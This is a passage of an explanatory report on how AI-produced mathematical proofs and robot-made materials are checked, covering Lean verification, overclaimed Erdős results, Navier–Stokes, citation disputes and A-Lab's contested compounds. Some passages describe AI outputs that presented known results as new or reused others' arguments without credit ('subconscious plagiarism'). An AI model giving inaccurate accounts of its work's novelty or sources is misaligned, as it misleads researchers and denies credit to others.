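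Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted his results as they came in. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement and that the theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Lean's own kernel had accepted the files one by one but was still checking the exported proof that evening. A second kernel, nanoda, accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in just over three.

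A few of Sutherland's checks were inconclusive at first. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one of the constructions the proof uses. Five files exceeded the default time limit of another checker, lean4lean, and passed when he raised the limit. Neither event counts against the proof, since neither checker had found an error.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled the proof from the archive Alpöge had published. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all four of his checks finished without errors on November 21. He and Sutherland both used Claude Code to help run their checks, and it is made by Anthropic, the company whose result they were checking. However, people outside Anthropic wrote the kernels, and the two mathematicians published enough files for anyone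 to repeat the checks without Claude.

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their statement. The claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true was confirmed about a day after the announcement. The Lean files cannot establish how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

### VP ≠ VNP and 3SUM

Another way to confirm a theorem is for someone else to prove it too. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the difficulty of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

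The statement compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a 2×2 grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20×20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps, because the minus signs let most of the terms cancel. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

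Anthropic and OpenAI both released Lean versions, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A second proof on paper is valuable if it takes a different route, because it is unlikely to repeat a mistake in the first. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a mistake is more likely to be in the formal statement than in the proof, and a second team may notice it if they write their own definitions. The companies are also rivals, so neither had a motive to support the other's result. The theorem is confirmed, and Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

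Alman and Vassilevska Williams scrutinized an AI proof about the 3SUM problem by rewriting it. The problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and many researchers had assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers it to 1.9992. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

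An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the result is confirmed. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that she and Alman simplified and strengthened the proof. That required knowing which steps the proof depends on, so they probably examined it more closely than a referee would have.

The new exponent makes little practical difference. For a list of a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than *n*², before counting any extra work the new method requires. The result matters for theory because researchers had assumed that these two problems have no faster methods, and had used that assumption to argue the same about many other problems. Those arguments no longer hold as stated.

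### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Checking takes longer when hundreds of results arrive at once. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that, by OpenAI's account, its models worked for an average of three hours on each result.

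Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse, had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. One of the three was about Weil classes, which are objects in algebraic geometry.

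Sign errors are easy to miss because the lines that follow can look sensible. Suppose a calculation should give *a*² − *b*² but the author writes *a*² + *b*². The wrong expression is positive unless both numbers are zero, so the author can otherwise divide by it safely, but the correct expression is zero whenever *a* equals *b*, so the division may be impossible. A reader who checks the division will find nothing wrong unless they also go back to the line where the sign changed.

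None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Buzzard estimated that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. In the same post, he counted 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% of the papers if each theorem came from a different paper. OpenAI had warned in the project's description that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

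For about 38 of the 290 papers, or 13%, the Lean code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean file proves a corollary that Buzzard considers impressive, but it does not prove the conjecture, and OpenAI had not said that it did. Buzzard had the impression that the company had published the collection before finishing some of the Lean versions.

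OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts within days. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. A company spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI would correct errors where it could and withdraw papers it could not repair. On November 12, Buzzard still counted only three withdrawals.

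The three manuscripts, 0.4% of the 722, are only those in which someone had found an error that OpenAI could not repair. The collection's error rate may be higher, because experts cannot read 722 research papers in five weeks. A paper's main theorem is correct if Lean code proves it and passes Buzzard's four tests. Buzzard wrote that people had not yet run all of these tests on many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect failures. Papers that have no complete Lean proof and that no expert has read remain unverified.

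The withdrawals also show why the papers should not be treated as 722 separate results: an error in a construction that several papers share can invalidate all of them. Someone with limited time would do well to start by checking the papers that the most others depend on.

### What mathematicians gain from an unexplained proof

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions now hold without that assumption. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating the number of primes below *x* is off by less than √*x* · ln *x* / 8π for every *x* from 2,657 up. There are about 4.4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰, far too many for any computer to count. Schoenfeld's result now guarantees that the formula gives their number to better than one part in 10⁴⁶.

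The proof has so far been much less useful for explaining why the hypothesis is true. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Alpöge said that the proof draws on "an astounding amount of mathematics" that he was still trying to absorb. When he asked AI for a version in ordinary language, it produced more than 250,000 pages of what he called unreadable "slop". He plans to simplify the argument and then write a proper account.

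Others started to work out the proof's structure within hours. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides it into three stages. The first uses advanced number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The limit holds everywhere on stretches from *Y* to *Y*^1.5, for arbitrarily large values of *Y*. In the second stage, a zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums above this limit somewhere in one of those stretches, so no such zero exists. The last stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Any zero to the left of the line, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, would have a mirror image to the right, so there are no other zeros on the left.

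Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. Computers have also checked the other two stages separately, taking the upper limit as given, so a mathematician can study them without first mastering the hard part. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the whole argument with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, dated November 22, was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The Lean proof has no gaps at these points, but they still lack an explanation that people can follow.

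Friedman believes results Lean has verified, but he describes this as basically an appeal to authority. In his view, he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. By that standard, very few people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, although there is no longer any reasonable doubt about it. Mathematicians have always relied on proofs they have not read, but in the past at least the author usually understood them.

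A correct formal proof can still be of little use to people who want to build on it. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times the size of Mathlib. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, it follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, while Buzzard's project has been formalizing a more modern approach. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean. But they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think rushing would be more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

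Checked proofs are at least easier to simplify safely, because a computer can test each new version against the same statement. On November 25, five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein ran the shorter proof through six kernels, which all accepted it the next day. Sernau's team also released a longer edition of about 300,000 lines for people who want to read the proof.

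## Checking that a mathematical result is new and answers the question asked

A proof can pass Lean's checks and still prove something that has been in print for decades. It may also prove a theorem slightly different from the one mathematicians cared about, or depend on an idea from an earlier paper that the announcement didn't mention. To find these faults, people have to search the literature and ask specialists, which can take longer than checking the proof.

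### The ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems Erdős had scattered across his letters and more than a thousand papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he meant the list for his own use and put it on a website so he could access it from anywhere. The site labels each problem "open" or "solved".

Bloom labels a problem "open" if he does not know of a solution. According to a more exact description quoted in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the label means that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. An "open" problem may therefore already have a published solution that a better search could find.

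In *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, Howlett (2026) reports that Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site in October 2025 and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He typed it into ChatGPT, which found a published solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work at OpenAI, and they used ChatGPT to find old solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

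Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, then wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. One of them, Sébastien Bubeck, wrote that the model had "found solutions", which could mean that it worked them out or that it found them in published work. The Decoder notes that he knew what GPT-5 had actually contributed.

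Bloom called the posts claiming that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems "a dramatic misinterpretation", because it had only found papers he had missed. Weil and his colleagues withdrew the claim, admitting the mistake and deleting most of the posts.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that ChatGPT can find solutions a specialist has overlooked. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site moved from "open" to "solved", or between five and six a month. AI tools then helped move about 100 more between October and mid-February, roughly 25 a month. Howlett reports that most of that help was literature search.

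### Problems 333 and 728

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for Erdős Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained the proof from a language model. Barreto believed this was the first time a language model had, on its own, solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved.

A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a paper published in 1977. Barreto, who had now made this mistake twice, asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly for problems marked as open. The 1977 paper narrows the claim about Problem 333, since the model had at best rediscovered a known answer.

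By January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. They checked the logic with Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic. This time nobody could find an earlier solution, so the claim is confirmed. The method is less original than the theorem. Barreto has stressed that the argument closely follows earlier arguments by humans, and it appears to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

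### From 700 open problems to four new answers

Barreto also belonged to a team of 24 researchers, led by Google DeepMind, that recorded how many answers it discarded and why. From December 2 to 9, 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

| Stage | Answers left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
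| The team gave the agent every open problem | 700 | |
| The agent's built-in checker rated the answer as possibly correct | 212 | 488 (70%) |
| Mathematicians could grade the answer as right or wrong | 200 | 12 (6%) |
| The proof was correct | 63 | 137 (68.5%) |
| The proof answered the question Erdős meant | 13 | 50 (79%) |
| Nobody found the answer in earlier work | 4 | 9 (69%) |

The four new answers cover 0.6% of the 700 problems. The team did not have enough experts to grade everything, so some of the 488 answers that the agent's own checker rejected may be correct.

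A perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed answers and accepted the 63 correct ones, but 59 of those 63 were not new answers to Erdős's questions.

The 50 answers that missed the point were often trivial. Usually the agent had misread a technical term because the team had not given it the definitions on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two ways of combining lists of numbers, and a question that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Additive convolution computes the sixth entry of the result by pairing entries whose positions add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution pairs entries whose positions multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3.

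Sometimes the question itself was faulty. The agent gave a correct and fairly difficult solution to Problem 75 as the site stated it. Outside experts then told the team that this was not the intended problem. Bloom had copied it accurately from a paper in which Erdős had misstated it.

The agent found five of the other nine answers in published papers. It seemed to have worked out the remaining four itself, but people later found that each was already known. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, though the paper's authors apparently did not realize they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

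Feng and colleagues read the agent's logs to make sure that it had not copied these four solutions during the run, but they could not rule out that Gemini had learned the solutions in training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces learned material without citing the source.

The four answers that survived are modest, and the team's experts judged that none would make a research paper by itself. One follows immediately from published theorems, and two settle only part of a problem. The fourth, for Problem 1051, is the most substantial, and the team later extended it into a separate research paper.

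Searching for earlier solutions and working out what Erdős had meant took longer than any other step. The team at one point had nine apparently new solutions. That number fell as the team searched, fell again after it showed its solutions to outside experts, and fell again after publication. Every reduction was due to earlier work found in the literature rather than a mathematical error. The paper therefore treats its count of new results as an upper bound.

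Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians don't usually duplicate each other's results this often. They suspect that many of these solutions were so simple that anyone who found one earlier would not have thought it worth publishing. If so, the problems had stayed open because they were obscure and few people had tried them.

Models have become much better at proofs since December 2025. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. Better proofs reduce the number of flawed answers, but a correct proof can still be based on a misreading of the question or repeat a known result.

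### Navier–Stokes with and without an outside force

A new and important theorem can still leave open the question specialists most wanted answered. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced that an internal model had solved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

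∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure divided by its density, ν measures its viscosity (internal friction), and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity, per unit of mass. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it per unit of mass. The prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time.

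The official description offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them would solve the problem. Statement A is that with no outside force, a smooth flow always stays smooth. Statement C is that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, the flow does not stay smooth. Statements B and D are the corresponding statements for a fluid whose motion repeats at regular intervals through space. A and C would both be true if a smooth flow could stop being smooth only under certain outside forces.

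OpenAI's model proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives a vortex that spirals inward and becomes long and thin. The center of the vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite.

The force makes this approach possible because anyone can pick a flow, then rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it. For a flow that reaches unlimited speed, that force would normally be unlimited too. In OpenAI's solution, the other terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

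Most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem, because they want to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize problem was settled but "the most important problem is unsolved." The mathematician Diego Córdoba defended including a force, since every known fluid is subject to one. However, the force in OpenAI's proof is much more complicated than gravity, and somebody would have to design it specially.

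On September 17 three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method could not be extended to the case without a force. If the force is removed, the blow-up disappears.

OpenAI's claim is confirmed as worded, because the company named the two statements it had proved and said that an outside force acts on the fluid. The broader claim that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes" has to be narrowed to the version with a force.

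Two months later, on November 20, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved, with heavy use of AI, that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof comes with a Lean version. Tao says that the proof's general strategy is clear but that the paper needs more work to be properly written.

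The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded the prize. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (September 2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the evaluation would be deliberately unhurried. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) adds that the institute's rules require both a correct proof and broad acceptance based on understanding. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money.

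### The August result on the zeta function

Three months before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic published a partial result that was easy to mistake for a proof. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros, not counting −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on the critical line. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

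Even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, so 67.2% is not two-thirds of a proof. There are infinitely many zeros, and the percentage describes what happens in the long run. Square numbers show why this matters. Among the first million whole numbers, 1,000 are squares, so 99.9% are not. Among the first trillion, 99.9999% are not. The share of non-squares approaches 100%, yet there are infinitely many squares. Similarly, "100% of zeros" could have left some zeros off the line, and a single one would have made the hypothesis false.

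Anthropic said plainly that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* still described the two questions as similar enough to be misleading. James Maynard of Oxford told the magazine that he saw no way to prove the hypothesis with such methods. He called the result an interesting contribution and praised Anthropic for not overhyping it and for crediting earlier work.

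Claude combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by Aryan and by a group of four other mathematicians. AI agents working under Claude downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone already had the result. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice.

The claim is confirmed. In September, *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) reached the same bound by a simpler argument and proved two estimates that were not in Claude's paper. The proof of the full hypothesis in November raised the known share of zeros on the line from at least 67.2% to all of them.

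### Ten results from Astra

A theorem may also be new even if the ideas behind it are someone else's. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all ten cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model failed to solve.

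In its original announcement, OpenAI said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists disputed this within days. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two of the most exciting results relied on recent ideas without properly citing them.

One result concerns the share of a space with a very large number of dimensions, such as 1,000, that equal balls can fill. Nobody knows the best arrangement, so mathematicians look for upper bounds on this share. Astra's proof gives a lower, and therefore better, upper bound. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with Henry Cohn, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. He called this plagiarism and said it pointed to research misconduct.

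Miller had good evidence that OpenAI had not properly credited his paper. He wrote in *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned it as the first result. flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a critical blog post, notes that OpenAI cited the paper once, but only for a preliminary step.

The evidence that anyone at OpenAI acted deliberately is weaker. The single citation shows that those who prepared the manuscript had some knowledge of the paper, but they may not have noticed that it also contained the manuscript's main argument. Miller himself wrote that he could not say how the problem had arisen.

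The other disputed result is about groups, collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is "sofic" if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as desired (Rényi Institute, 2026). Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra constructed one that is not.

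The key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge argued that these papers showed people had still been making progress. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas when writing the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. Thom called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary."

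Henry Yuen had a similar experience with a third result, on quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he says the proof starts where his own 2016 paper left off and gets past the limits of his method. He was pleased by this but disappointed with the writing, which spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial step as if it were obvious. A reader who cannot easily find the new idea will have trouble judging how new it is.

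OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It planned small updates to the paper. It also changed the announcement to describe each problem as "long-standing" and removed the mention of a decade without progress.

Miller and Fournier-Facio objected to missing credit and exaggerated novelty, but neither said the theorems were false. Mathematicians quickly began to build on the non-sofic group. MathWorld lists papers from August by Fournier-Facio and by Kun and Thom that construct further examples. The theorems on sphere packing and non-sofic groups are new, but OpenAI had to restate how much they relied on earlier work, which narrows the claim about them.

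### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes

The dispute over Navier–Stokes involved unpublished work as well as published papers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the basic method to Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force, so that the combined flow blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But the combined force was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

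Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up this method as a personal project. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth force. They wanted more time to make the proof readable, but word of their progress reached OpenAI, and the pair published just before midnight on September 7. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later.

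OpenAI says it started work on September 1 after hearing a rumor that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and later realized the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It gave groups of AI agents all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, and a group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof after 88 hours. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a force. Nobody disputes that OpenAI was first to publish a proof for Navier–Stokes.

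Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into the company's tools. He said he did not know and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

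This question remains undecided, and outsiders have little chance of settling it because OpenAI holds the training data. Comparing the proofs would not be enough, because both groups could have taken a shared idea from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, but a model can learn something useful from a draft without reproducing its argument.

Thom has asked the same question about the non-sofic group because he had discussed related mathematics in private ChatGPT sessions. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that he considers OpenAI's reply to him misleading and that the company had not publicly responded to his posts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

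### How to search for earlier work

Most of the mistakes above came to light through ordinary searching, often within hours or days of the announcement. The people making the announcement could have done much of that searching first:

1. Write out the exact statement with all its definitions, and compare it with the original source and any later versions. For Problem 75, this would mean asking a specialist whether Erdős had stated it correctly.
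2. Read what the person who posed the problem published afterwards. Erdős had settled Problem 333 himself.
3. Search for the result without using the problem's name. The 1981 paper that answers Problem 1089 would not turn up in a search for Erdős problems. Try older terminology, more general theorems and competition questions. Language models are useful here because they can match two descriptions that share few words.
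4. Search for the main steps of the proof separately from the theorem. Miller's paper did not contain Astra's final result, but it was easy to find by searching for the method.
5. Follow the references in the closest papers, and look up later work that cites them.
6. Look beyond journals. Martin Hairer, one of the First Proof organizers, overlooked a partial proof of his own test problem on an archived copy of his website.
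7. Send the proof to specialists, including the authors of the closest papers, and give them time to read it. Yuen received a draft of the quantum result only a couple of days before he wrote about it, and had been too busy to look.
8. Check the AI system's logs for papers that it opened during the work. This can reveal direct copying, but not what the model absorbed in training.

Anyone who searches for earlier proofs should publish which databases they used, what they searched for and when, so that others can look in places they did not. A new proof can still be valuable if an earlier one exists. An AI-generated solution to Problem 281 turned out not to be the first, but its argument differs from the earlier one, so the claim could be restated as a new proof of a known result.

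No search can prove that an earlier solution doesn't exist, so researchers can only report that they looked in certain places and found nothing. Feng and colleagues described their solutions as the first "as far as we can tell", invited the public to look for earlier ones, and added notes to the paper as new information came in.

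## Checking predicted and robot-made materials

Chemists who announce a new material have to search earlier literature, make the material, and work out what they have made. On November 29, 2023, Nature published two papers on systems that seemed to automate much of this work. In one, Google DeepMind used an AI system called GNoME to predict 2.2 million crystal structures. In the other, a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, a laboratory run by robots and AI, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

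Claims like these need three checks. Researchers calculate whether the predicted crystal is stable enough to exist, use X-rays to test whether the powder from the furnace contains it, and search collections such as the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which has more than 200,000 entries, for reports that someone had already made it.

### Whether a crystal is stable

A crystal is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Researchers estimate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), a method based on quantum mechanics, and compare it with the lowest energy the same atoms could have as any other compound or mixture of compounds. Chemists call the difference the "energy above the convex hull", because these lowest energies form a boundary called the convex hull on a graph of energy against composition.

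Suppose a predicted oxide has an energy 30 milli-electronvolts (meV) per atom higher than a mixture of two simpler oxides. It would tend to break down into them, but it might survive if the breakdown is very slow. Diamond lasts for this reason, even though graphite is the more stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure.

DFT calculations of a material's stability can be wrong. The original A-Lab paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reports that every attempt to make one target, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, produced LaMnO₃ instead. DFT had placed LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, which should have made it very unstable, but chemists have often made it. This error made the target look more stable than it was.

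All 58 of A-Lab's targets were on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it. Within that narrow range, the team found no clear relationship between a target's calculated stability and whether the lab succeeded in making it.

### Identifying a powder with X-rays

A-Lab's products are powders, made up of tiny crystals that point in every direction. In powder X-ray diffraction, an instrument directs X-rays of one wavelength at the powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers. Waves that bounce off successive layers reinforce each other only at angles that satisfy

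λ = 2*d* sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the X-rays and the layers. The instrument therefore records a series of peaks, usually plotted against 2θ. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms are where.

To identify the powder, a chemist proposes a structure, calculates the pattern it should produce, and adjusts details such as the layer spacing until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This procedure is called Rietveld refinement. If the powder is a mixture, the calculation has to include every compound in it.

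Even if a proposed structure fits the measured pattern well, another structure might fit it equally well. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that chemists must also try to fit the pattern with the starting ingredients and with known compounds that could have formed from them.

One of A-Lab's samples was supposed to be Ba₂ZrSnO₆, but the team's model left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two known barium compounds plus tin oxide and zirconium oxide. In their fit, the barium compounds made up 65% of the powder by weight, and the other 35% was tin oxide and zirconium oxide, both unreacted starting ingredients.

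### Ordered and disordered crystals

Chemically similar atoms can often take each other's places in a crystal. A crystal is disordered when two or more kinds of atom share one set of positions more or less at random, and ordered when each kind has its own set. A standard DFT calculation requires a specific atom at each position, so databases of calculated crystals contain ordered structures even where the real compound is disordered. The A-Lab team chose its targets from one such database, the Materials Project.

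One of the targets was Mg₃NiO₄. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and they can mix in any proportion to form a disordered crystal, called a solid solution. The Materials Project instead predicted an ordered crystal in which metal layers that are half nickel alternate with layers of only magnesium. This pattern repeats every 4.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). With a common X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, sin θ is 1.54 / (2 × 4.2), or 0.183, so the ordered crystal should have a peak where 2θ is about 21.1°.

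The disordered crystal has no peak there because every layer has the same average composition, so the waves from each layer cancel those from the next. A-Lab's sample had no peak there either, which is strong evidence that its metal atoms were disordered.

The size of the repeating unit pointed to the same conclusion. It was 4.203 ångströms across in the sample, compared with 4.214 in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. That is about 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for an ordinary solid solution with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms.

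An ordered model can still seem to fit a disordered compound because their strongest peaks nearly coincide. A missing small peak may barely change the overall fit score, even though that peak is the only evidence of order. Ordered models also tend to have less symmetry, which gives the software more numbers to adjust.

For some compounds, even a careful X-ray measurement cannot show whether the predicted material was made. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have nearly the same number, 50 and 51. The predicted crystal Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, in which tin and antimony are ordered, therefore has almost the same X-ray pattern as a known compound in which they are mixed at random. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had probably made the known compound, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, so neutron diffraction can sometimes distinguish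 atoms that X-ray diffraction cannot.

Heat favors disorder, but most DFT stability calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero. If equal numbers of two metals share a set of positions at random, the disorder lowers the crystal's free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is 76 meV. In another target, MgTi₂NiO₆, two of every ten atoms could share positions in this way, so the reduction would be about 15 meV per atom. That is more than the 10 meV margin the A-Lab team allowed when choosing targets. A furnace may therefore produce a disordered crystal even if the ordered one has the lower energy at absolute zero.

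### How A-Lab made its compounds

The team selected 58 targets and supplied the ingredients. For each target, a machine learning model proposed up to five recipes based on similar compounds in the literature, and a second model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and took it to the X-ray instrument. Other AI models then interpreted the resulting X-ray pattern. If the target made up less than half the product, another algorithm used the results so far to suggest a better recipe.

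According to Szymanski and colleagues, 35 of the 41 successes came from recipes based on the literature, and the other six came from the algorithm that revised those recipes. The lab tried 355 recipes, and 130 of them produced their target.

The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ formed two intermediate compounds that left little energy to drive the last step of the reaction. The algorithm identified this problem and selected ingredients that avoided those intermediates, and the yield rose by about 70%. This is some of the better evidence for the AI's contribution, because the critics later agreed that A-Lab had convincingly made the compound.

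### The critique

Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, wrote on X that it had very serious problems. Leslie Schoop of Princeton contacted him, and they assembled the group that wrote the critique with Leeman. The group examined 43 compounds, including two that the A-Lab team had obtained by regrinding and reheating the lab's powders by hand.

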